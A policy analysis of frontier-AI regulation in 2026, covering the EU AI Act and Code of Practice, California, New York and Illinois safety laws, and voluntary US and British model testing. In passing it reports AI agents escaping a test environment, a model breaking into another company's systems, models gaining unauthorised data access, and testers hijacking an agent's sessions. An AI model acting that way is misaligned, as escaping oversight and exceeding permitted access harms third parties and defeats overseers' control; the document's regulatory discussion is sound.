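The AI Office could still object to B's limit. According to the European Commission's Code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so officials could find that B had failed in its legal duty to reduce systemic risk. However, the law contains no figure they could compare with B's. A developer can also loosen its criteria later if it records and explains the change. The regulator could then see that the developer had weakened a promise to pause development, but this requirement would not prevent the developer from doing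 so.

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because a figure that officials chose in 2025 might have been badly wrong, and the AI Office can learn a lot by comparing rival companies' unredacted frameworks. The Office might eventually tell developers which limits it will accept. Until it does, the Act is not a gold standard in the reference sense, because the same model can pass or fail depending on who made it.

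### What signing gains a developer

A company that signs the Code has a ready-made way to show that it complies with the Act. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Companies that refuse to sign must still obey the Act, but have to devise their own way to show that they do.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. As of January 2026, major Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed.

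Because Meta refused to sign the Code, the five-day reporting deadline did not apply when the company's model broke into another company's systems in 2026. At most, Meta had to report the incident "without undue delay", a phrase that its lawyers and the AI Office could interpret quite differently.

### Missing standards and the Digital Omnibus

EU product laws usually state a goal in general terms and leave the details to technical standards. When the EU formally recognises such a standard, it becomes a "harmonised standard", and the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. The AI Act takes this approach to high-risk uses such as hiring, but the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline for the standards.

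Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the company finds its software agrees with experienced recruiters 85% of the time. A standard could specify how to measure accuracy, on which groups of applicants, and perhaps what score is enough. Without one, the company has to choose its own measure and hope the authorities accept it. The regulator, in turn, has to establish what "appropriate" means before it can show that anyone fell short. The law would still work, since courts often apply vague terms such as "reasonable care", but they usually have earlier cases to draw on, and with AI the first few companies would have to pay for the litigation that produces those cases.

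The lack of standards was a main reason for the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that postponed the high-risk rules. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those rules would have applied. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the new dates:

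| Rules | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

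*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended Act, found that the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force. The claim that the EU delayed the AI Act is therefore true of hiring software but not of frontier models. The Omnibus may still affect frontier rules indirectly, because it gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of those built into very large online platforms. Christoph warned that this would stretch the office further.

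No harmonised standard yet exists for frontier models. Article 55 requires evaluation with "standardised protocols", but the Commission's 2023 standards request to CEN and CENELEC concerned high-risk uses. Developers can rely on the Code until a harmonised standard exists, so a voluntary document that lets each company set its own limits currently takes the place of a technical standard.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

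In May 2026 Christoph wondered whether the AI Office would start with routine requests or wait for something to go wrong. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

The office then faced a harder case in the summer's intrusions. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall over particular incidents. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission.

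Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, a story summarised in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Commissioner Virkkunen confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but did not name the recipients. Both companies came under scrutiny even though they had signed the Code.

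The Act may not cover the OpenAI breakout. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act therefore does not cover testing. But Article 55 expressly mentions risks that stem from a model's "development". One of the two models in the breakout was already public, which makes the exemption harder to claim for that model.

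The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also argues that a developer that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service has generally placed the model on the market. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. A court might have to decide whether a cybersecurity test counts as putting a system into service. If the lawyers are right, Europe's strictest frontier rules do not apply to a model at the stage when some of the worst known incidents occurred.

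By early December the Commission had announced no fine or recall under these rules, but four months is too short a time to judge its resolve. Christoph notes that the Commission opened several cases in the first year of the Digital Services Act's rules for large platforms, and none led to a fine in that time. The Commission is also using that law against AI products. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of the social network X over sexual images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

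### Would the rules spread by themselves?

Companies sometimes follow EU rules everywhere because that is cheaper than running two versions of their business. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own companies already comply. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the theory in a 2020 book. She argues that the effect occurs only under five conditions. Frontier models meet some of these conditions better than others.

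The EU has about 450 million mostly prosperous inhabitants, and few companies would readily give up that many customers. Most of the leading American developers signed the Code, which suggests that they intend to stay in the EU market.

A regulator needs both expertise and the power to punish. The AI Office can impose large fines and has a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts, but its safety staff of about 40 will struggle to examine every major model closely. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* (July 2026) promises more capacity for evaluating models, to be operational by 2027.

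Companies apply the strictest rule everywhere they operate because it usually satisfies the laxer ones too. The EU's procedures are demanding, especially on outside evaluation and security. But if a developer sets its own limits on risk, the limits it applies abroad to comply with EU rules may reflect its own policy rather than the EU's.

One of Bradford's conditions is that the targets of regulation cannot move away. Bradford contrasts consumers, who mostly stay where they are, with capital, which can leave. The AI Act applies when a company offers a model in Europe, so a company that wants European customers cannot avoid it by moving its laboratory to Texas. The condition holds well for sales but much less well for testing and internal use, which often take place outside Europe and before any sale.

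Training a frontier model is so expensive that developers are unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data to satisfy the AI Office, users in Brazil get the same model. Protecting the weights also benefits other countries, because a thief can use a stolen copy anywhere. But other measures are easy to limit to Europe. A developer can block users by location, add a filter for one region, or send a detailed report only to the AI Office.

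The effect should therefore be strongest for rules about training, evaluation and security, and weakest for rules about reporting and access. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the Safety and Security chapter might show which practices would shape global expectations. American state laws now resemble parts of the chapter, but American and European legislators could both have borrowed from safety frameworks that several developers had published before the Code existed.

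### Do developers keep products out of Europe?

A common objection is that strict rules will leave Europeans with older or fewer AI products. Companies have delayed or withheld some products in the EU. Google opened its Bard chatbot to American and British users in March 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until that July. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next image-capable Llama models in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

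Both cases predate the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and arose mainly from data protection law. They show that companies will hold products back from Europe, but not that the frontier safety rules lead them to do so. In the July 2026 remarks, Virkkunen insisted that Europeans "must have access" to models with advanced cyber capabilities, so she was probably worried that they might not get it. Cornelißen reports that in September the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

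There is some evidence against the objection, though it is also incomplete. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández, so it was not shutting Europe out altogether. The Code's direct demands on a release schedule are also modest. Twenty business days of testing can run alongside a developer's other preparations, and the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith.

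A cautious legal department might still delay a release longer than the rules require, especially when a fine could reach 3% of worldwide turnover and nobody is sure what the AI Office will accept. The best way to check for such delays would be to compare the European and American release dates of the same models before and after August 2025. Even a clear gap would be hard to judge, because a month's delay could protect Europeans from a fault that American users discovered first.

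## Published safety plans and audits: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois regulate many of the same developers as the EU, but their laws are much shorter and give no official the power to withdraw a model. All three require large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, and to follow them or face a fine. CSIS sees a consensus forming around such frameworks and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it.

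Before these laws, a developer that promised to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, and then skipped a test, risked little more than bad publicity. In California, the attorney general can now sue that developer for breaking its own plan, without having to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed.

Legislators chose this design partly because they did not know which detailed rules would work. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so California trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and expects officials to verify it.

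### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and defines two classes of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any further training after the first run. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

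Under *California SB 53* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large developers have to write a safety framework, and the clause on fines covers only them. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a model above the threshold would have duties under the law but would face no fine for neglecting them. In the preamble, the legislature conceded that smaller companies' models might also become dangerous and that it might then need another law.

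A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including the capabilities that would make a model a catastrophic risk, the safeguards against that risk, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased model weights. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that the developer must update the framework every year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

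SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models that a company uses only internally. The framework must cover the risks of internal use, such as a model evading monitoring. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

The definition of catastrophic risk depends on both the size of the harm and how it comes about. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. It must do so in one of three ways:

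- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

An AI agent that stole $1.2 billion from a bank in one unsupervised attack would qualify. A medical chatbot whose bad advice killed 60 patients probably would not, because bad advice is not on the list. A false rumour that cut the value of a company's shares by $5 billion would not qualify either, because the law does not count lost share value as property damage.

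The risk also has to be "foreseeable and material", but SB 53 sets no probability threshold for those words. One developer could treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year as too small to matter while another used a threshold of one in a million, and a court would find nothing in the statute to determine which was wrong.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

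SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them, or use a contract to silence them, if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or that it has broken the law. They can report these concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee monthly on their response.

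These employees are important because California has no inspectors for frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Outsiders may also see only part of the record, because developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the original for five years.

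Only the attorney general can sue for a fine, which is at most $1 million per violation. A developer with revenues of $10 billion a year takes in that much in about 53 minutes. The AI Act's maximum for the same company would be $300 million. Fines for multiple violations can add up, but the fine alone is unlikely to sway an executive weighing a month's delay to a major release, though the embarrassment of losing a safety case to the state might.

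Earlier drafts of California's bill were tougher. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill's supporters met opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology now makes yearly recommendations on coverage, and the legislature has to act on them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

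### What New York and Illinois changed

New York nearly took a different approach. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The standard was vague, but the state would have applied it and developers could not have rewritten it. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed in March 2026, dropped the ban and closely follows SB 53.

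New York and California still differ in how quickly developers must report critical safety incidents. From 1 January 2027, New York will require a report within 72 hours of a developer learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. California's longer deadline will therefore probably matter little to companies that both laws cover. New York's "reasonable belief" test also partly addresses Arnold and Llerena's complaint that developers can wait until they are sure, but the suspected event must still fit the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

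New York also has a new office, in its Department of Financial Services, to run the RAISE Act and write rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. This may be the most important difference from California, because the office could add detail as the technology changes without waiting for a new statute.

The office is small so far. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). She said then that the state might also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". By mid-November the office had opened a register that large developers must join by 1 January, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). On 17 November the attorney general,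 Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the Act.

Keshav Narayan suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) that New York could also send confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

Illinois copied New York's deadline and fines and added a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties, including the audit, start a year later.

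| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

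### What an Illinois auditor examines

Illinois requires a developer that already qualifies as large on 1 January 2028 to hire an auditor every year from that date. A developer that qualifies later has 90 days to hire one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the most significant difference between Illinois's law and those of California and New York.

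The auditor has to decide whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's requirements on safety frameworks, which include following its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it left the state Senate, requires the auditor's report to describe any material departures from the requirements, explain why they happened and recommend improvements. The lead auditor signs the report, which must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the plan.

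If a developer promises in its framework to run three biology tests before each release, an auditor might compare the test dates with the release date and find that one test finished nine days after the release. That would be a departure from the plan, and the auditor would want to know who approved the release and why. But the auditor would not have to judge whether three tests were enough, or whether the model was safe. A financial audit has a similar limit, since it can confirm that a company's books are accurate without judging whether its investments are good.

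The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, according to Wilson Sonsini's summary of the enacted law. But the developer can impose security rules, which under the Senate's version could require the auditor to read documents on the company's premises and take no notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state also receives a redacted copy, so officials may know less about the audit than the company.

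The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Senate's version doesn't prevent it from hiring a more agreeable one the following year. The comparison with credit-rating agencies before 2008 applies here too, though less strongly than to a system with no rules on conflicts of interest.

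### The first year of SB 53

Singer and colleagues published their Carnegie report in November 2026, a little over a year after SB 53 passed. They observe that hypothetical dangers became documented in that time, as models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" that should not be the last.

Californian officials concluded that the escape of OpenAI's agents fell below the legal threshold for reporting, even though it was just the kind of event a state might want to hear about promptly. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Singer and colleagues list better information on serious incidents and a stronger system for evaluating models among the things California still needs.

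They also treat some basic choices as unsettled, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail matters most here, because a framework is hard to enforce if its author can make it as brief as they like.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, is more favourable to the basic design. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can, and because it holds developers to their safety commitments. The events of 2026 support his point about speed. If legislators had written a detailed rule on cybersecurity tests in 2025, they might well have assumed that the test environment would stay secure. But his argument supports transparency only as a first step, and it doesn't establish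 whether the commitments are any good.

Both reports come from people who study policy closely, but some who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined organisations with a stake in its recommendations. One of its writers now works at Anthropic and another at California's Office of Emergency Services, while a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves are relevant to the recommendations to trust companies and empower officials, though they don't make the analysis wrong.

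The first official figures should come in 2027. From January, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. Both will be anonymized and aggregated. If the first incident summary lists very few incidents, it will be hard to tell whether developers were careful or the definition of an incident was too narrow.

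### Can a developer comply by promising little?

The main objection to all three laws is that a developer who promises less has less to comply with. Suppose two imaginary companies, Juniper and Larch, have equally capable models. Juniper's framework commits it to run three named biology tests before every release, and to delay the release if the model does too well on two of them. Larch's framework commits it to assess biological risk by whatever methods it considers suitable. Both companies skip the tests to get ahead of a rival. Juniper has broken its framework and could owe $1 million, while Larch can argue that it complied because it considered a short internal discussion a suitable method.

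In this case the law penalises the company that made the more useful promise. A cautious lawyer at Juniper might then suggest replacing the three tests with "appropriate evaluations" in next year's framework. Juniper would have to publish and justify the change, but a sentence about flexibility could be enough.

California's statute offers some protection against an empty framework, because Larch has to address all ten matters on the state's list and a court might decide that a few evasive paragraphs do not describe its approach. But the statute sets no minimum number of tests and no limit on risk. The EU's Code of Practice sets neither, but the AI Office can object to a weak framework under the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk. California places no similar duty on developers for its attorney general to enforce.

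Supporters of these laws reply that publication will shame companies into promising more. This is plausible for well-known developers, because researchers, journalists and employees of rival firms read their frameworks. A hospital choosing between Juniper and Larch might also prefer the company with named tests. But the record so far is discouraging. According to the Future of Life Institute, four leading developers retreated from promises to pause development, even though outsiders could read those promises and compare versions. Publication helped the institute notice the retreat but did not prevent it. Some of those changes may predate SB 53, so they are imperfect evidence of how companies behave when they can be fined for breaking a promise.

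An audit makes it harder for companies to break a promise quietly, but it could make their promises either more or less specific. An auditor might complain that a framework is too vague to check, and a customer might notice. However, each specific commitment gives the auditor another possible failure to find, and the developer must publish any failure found within 30 days. Compliance audits therefore work best when someone other than the developer writes the rules.

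Ordinary liability law may be a better reason to expect higher standards. In 1928 two coal barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs towing them had no working radios, so their crews missed the storm warnings. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, but in 1932 an American appeals court held the tugs' owner liable in *The T.J. Hooper*. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

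Someone harmed by Larch's model could make a similar argument, using Juniper's published framework as evidence that better tests were available and affordable. This gives Larch a reason to match Juniper before anything goes wrong. However, the victim would have to show that the missing tests would have prevented the harm, which could be very difficult with a model whose failures nobody fully understands. The threat of a lawsuit is also weakest for the largest catastrophes, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. And if Juniper falls short of its own framework, a victim's lawyers can quote the framework in court, which gives Juniper's lawyers another reason to prefer vague wording.

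Another reply is that the strictest state will set national practice. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. The three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to a lawmakers' estimate reported by Dougherty (2026), so few developers could ignore them. New York's deadline and Illinois's audit could therefore spread to the rest of the country, but no required level of safety would spread with them, because none of the three states has one.

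The objection therefore seems correct about what the laws require, although the replies may explain why some companies will do more. Studies that score developers' frameworks could eventually show whether companies are promising more over time. Even Newsom admitted that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

### California's proposals of November and December 2026

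On 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom proposed going further. His recommendations, none of which is law, have four main parts: baseline safety standards, outside oversight of developers, an emergency power to shut models down, and limits on AI that improves itself.

Baseline standards would answer the objection about empty promises most directly, because Larch would have to meet the state's minimum whatever its own framework said. Outside oversight would give California the systematic check that SB 53 lacks. The shutdown power would be new in all three states. It is also a considerable change of position for Newsom, who in 2024 vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

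The fourth part concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, and each generation speeds up work on the next. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the campaign group Secure AI Project, thinks the full version could begin in 2027 but stresses that this is very uncertain. SB 53 is poorly suited to this process because a developer might use its best research models internally for months without releasing them, and would normally send the state a summary of the risks only once a quarter.

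Legislators introduced two bills on these subjects on 7 December, the first day of the new session. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes their main provisions. Attorney General Rob Bonta and two campaign groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, sponsor both bills.

| | SB 53 (in force) | AB 1, the ASSURE Act (bill) | SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (bill) |
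|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's main duty | Publish and follow its own framework | Assess and address severe threats before internal use or release | Report each month how it divides its computing resources |
| Outside check | None required | Evaluators whom the state assigns | Independent verification of the monthly reports |
| State's power to intervene | Sue for a fine | Suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency | Limit computing for frontier research and delay internal use of models that automate it |

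AB 1, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is closer to a conventional safety regime. The state would assign the evaluators, so a developer could not seek out a lenient one, as it might in Illinois. The Office of Emergency Services would issue the emergency orders, which could apply during training, when no outsider has a copy of the model. The bill would also strengthen whistleblower protections. Whether it would set a common standard depends on how precisely the bill, or the officials who apply it, define an adequate response to a threat. If a developer only has to "address" self-improvement, two evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether it had done enough.

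SB 27, from State Senator Josh Becker, would regulate the pace of research as well as individual models. Developers would report how much computing they devote to reducing risk, to research and development, and to serving customers. The state could then require a minimum share for reducing risk. If a developer used 5,000 of its 100,000 chips to reduce risk, a 10% minimum would require it to move another 5,000 from research or serving customers, or to buy about 5,600 new ones and use them all to reduce risk.

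Compliance with a rule like this is easier to measure than safety, but companies could comply without becoming much safer. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both less dangerous and a better product, so a developer would be tempted to count all of that work as risk reduction. To prevent this, the verifiers would need a fairly detailed definition of risk reduction. A minimum share also doesn't measure whether the work succeeds.

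Some in the industry also want binding limits. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in December that governments would need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, and that industry standards were not enough. It is unclear whether developers will support a law that lets a state agency ration their research.

Newsom's term as governor ends in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide whether to sign either bill. Congress may act first on a draft bill that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

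## Government testing by agreement: the United States and Britain

Neither Britain nor the American federal government requires developers to show that a new model is safe before they release it. Both have officials who test new models if the developer agrees. These testers can learn far more about a model than a state attorney general can from a published framework, but they cannot block its release.

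These tests depend on the developer's consent because an unreleased model sits on computers that the developer controls. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), a story by the Associated Press, contrasts this with cars. America's road safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national standards. The agency can buy those cars from a dealer, but officials have to ask for an unreleased AI model unless a law lets them demand it.

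### What testers get and what happens to their findings

Ordinary customers use a model with all its safeguards on, but government testers often get more access. If a model refuses every request, testers cannot easily tell whether it lacks dangerous knowledge or the safeguards are blocking it. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's defences against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI supplied versions with some safeguards removed and let the testers read the reasoning of an automated monitor.

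The findings normally go to the developer first. In September 2025 OpenAI said the American government's testing centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. The testers could take over a user's session about half the time by combining the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Testing by agreement worked well here, but the repair was quick and OpenAI chose to publicise it. If testers found a problem that required a three-month delay, the arrangement would come under more strain, and the public might never hear about the problem.

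### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the order prohibits any mandatory licence or official clearance for AI models. The order gives the work to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

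Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The review would go roughly like this:

1. The agencies measure the model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method.
2. If the model scores above a secret threshold, the NSA's director designates it a "covered frontier model".
3. The government invites the developer to provide access for up to 30 days before release.
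4. The government and the developer choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early and repair their own systems.
5. The developer releases the model when it likes.

It is unclear how the first step works in practice. Officials cannot know that a model exceeds the threshold until someone has tested it, so they presumably need some access before they formally request any.

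The review also has a narrower purpose than a safety test, and models do not pass or fail it the way aircraft designs pass or fail certification. The threshold is based on how well a model can hack, and the waiting period gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses it could exploit. A well-behaved model could therefore exceed the threshold, and a model that helps people make biological weapons could fall below it if it were bad at hacking.

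The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered four days would still be taking part. The longest American review lasts about 21 business days, close to the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice suggests as a minimum for most tests.

The administration finished the detailed framework for this review in August. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News on 3 August but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House planned to discuss the framework with companies the next day. At least part of it seems to have remained unpublished, because in October a think tank was still asking the government to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

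Mingyan Liu made that request in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu mainly objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. If the benchmarks missed a common kind of attack, for example, a dangerous model could escape designation, and neither its developer nor the public would know why.

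Liu proposes that research centres with long-standing government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they take no money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision. The centres would probably catch technical errors, but they depend on the Defense Department for much of their work, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

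The summer's intrusions led to another voluntary arrangement. In September, President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact. ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

### CAISSI, the American testing centre

A civilian body does the unclassified testing. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Despite the new name, its testing is not limited to systems more intelligent than people.

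CAISSI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main point of contact for testing. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover testing before and after release.

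The centre is also supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to help the United States dominate international standards. These are ordinary aims for a commerce ministry, but they make it harder for CAISI to act as a neutral judge. If it reported that an American model was safe and a European regulator disagreed, the regulator could reasonably wonder whether the centre's duty to promote American interests had influenced the report.

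CAISI is also small, and its leadership has been unstable. It receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could soften findings to please the industry,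 while others hope the move will bring the centre more attention and money.

The centre has also stopped publishing its research on how safely particular systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still publishes guidance on methods. NIST lists a recent document on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives an attacker.

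NIST's web pages also feature two of the centre's evaluations from earlier in 2026, of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Anyone can download these models' weights, so the centre needed nobody's consent to test them and had no future access to lose by publishing criticism. When it tests an American developer's unreleased model, it has to consider whether a harsh public report would make the company less willing to share the next one. Nobody has shown that this concern has changed a report, but it is a weakness of any tester that depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.

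### An industry-funded regulator

Some American proposals would give testers more money, and eventually more power, by copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that polices stockbrokers. Its member firms fund it through fees, and most brokers who deal with the public have to belong. It writes rules, inspects firms, fines them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

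An AI version would charge developers for testing their models. The standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed could work this way. A body with its own income would not depend on Congress for $10 million a year, and could pay salaries closer to those at AI companies. It could also change its tests faster than a government department can change a regulation.

FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, so it can survive losing a few. There are far fewer frontier developers. If five companies split an annual budget of $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million, which they could easily afford, but the regulator would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Membership would therefore have to be compulsory, and a law would probably have to fix the fees. The companies would also know much more about frontier models than almost anyone outside them, so they could easily come to dominate the rule-writing.

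A private regulator also needs a government agency above it. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not expel a firm on its own. No federal agency has the commission's role for AI. CAISI might take it on, but it would need far more staff and the legal authority to overrule the private regulator.

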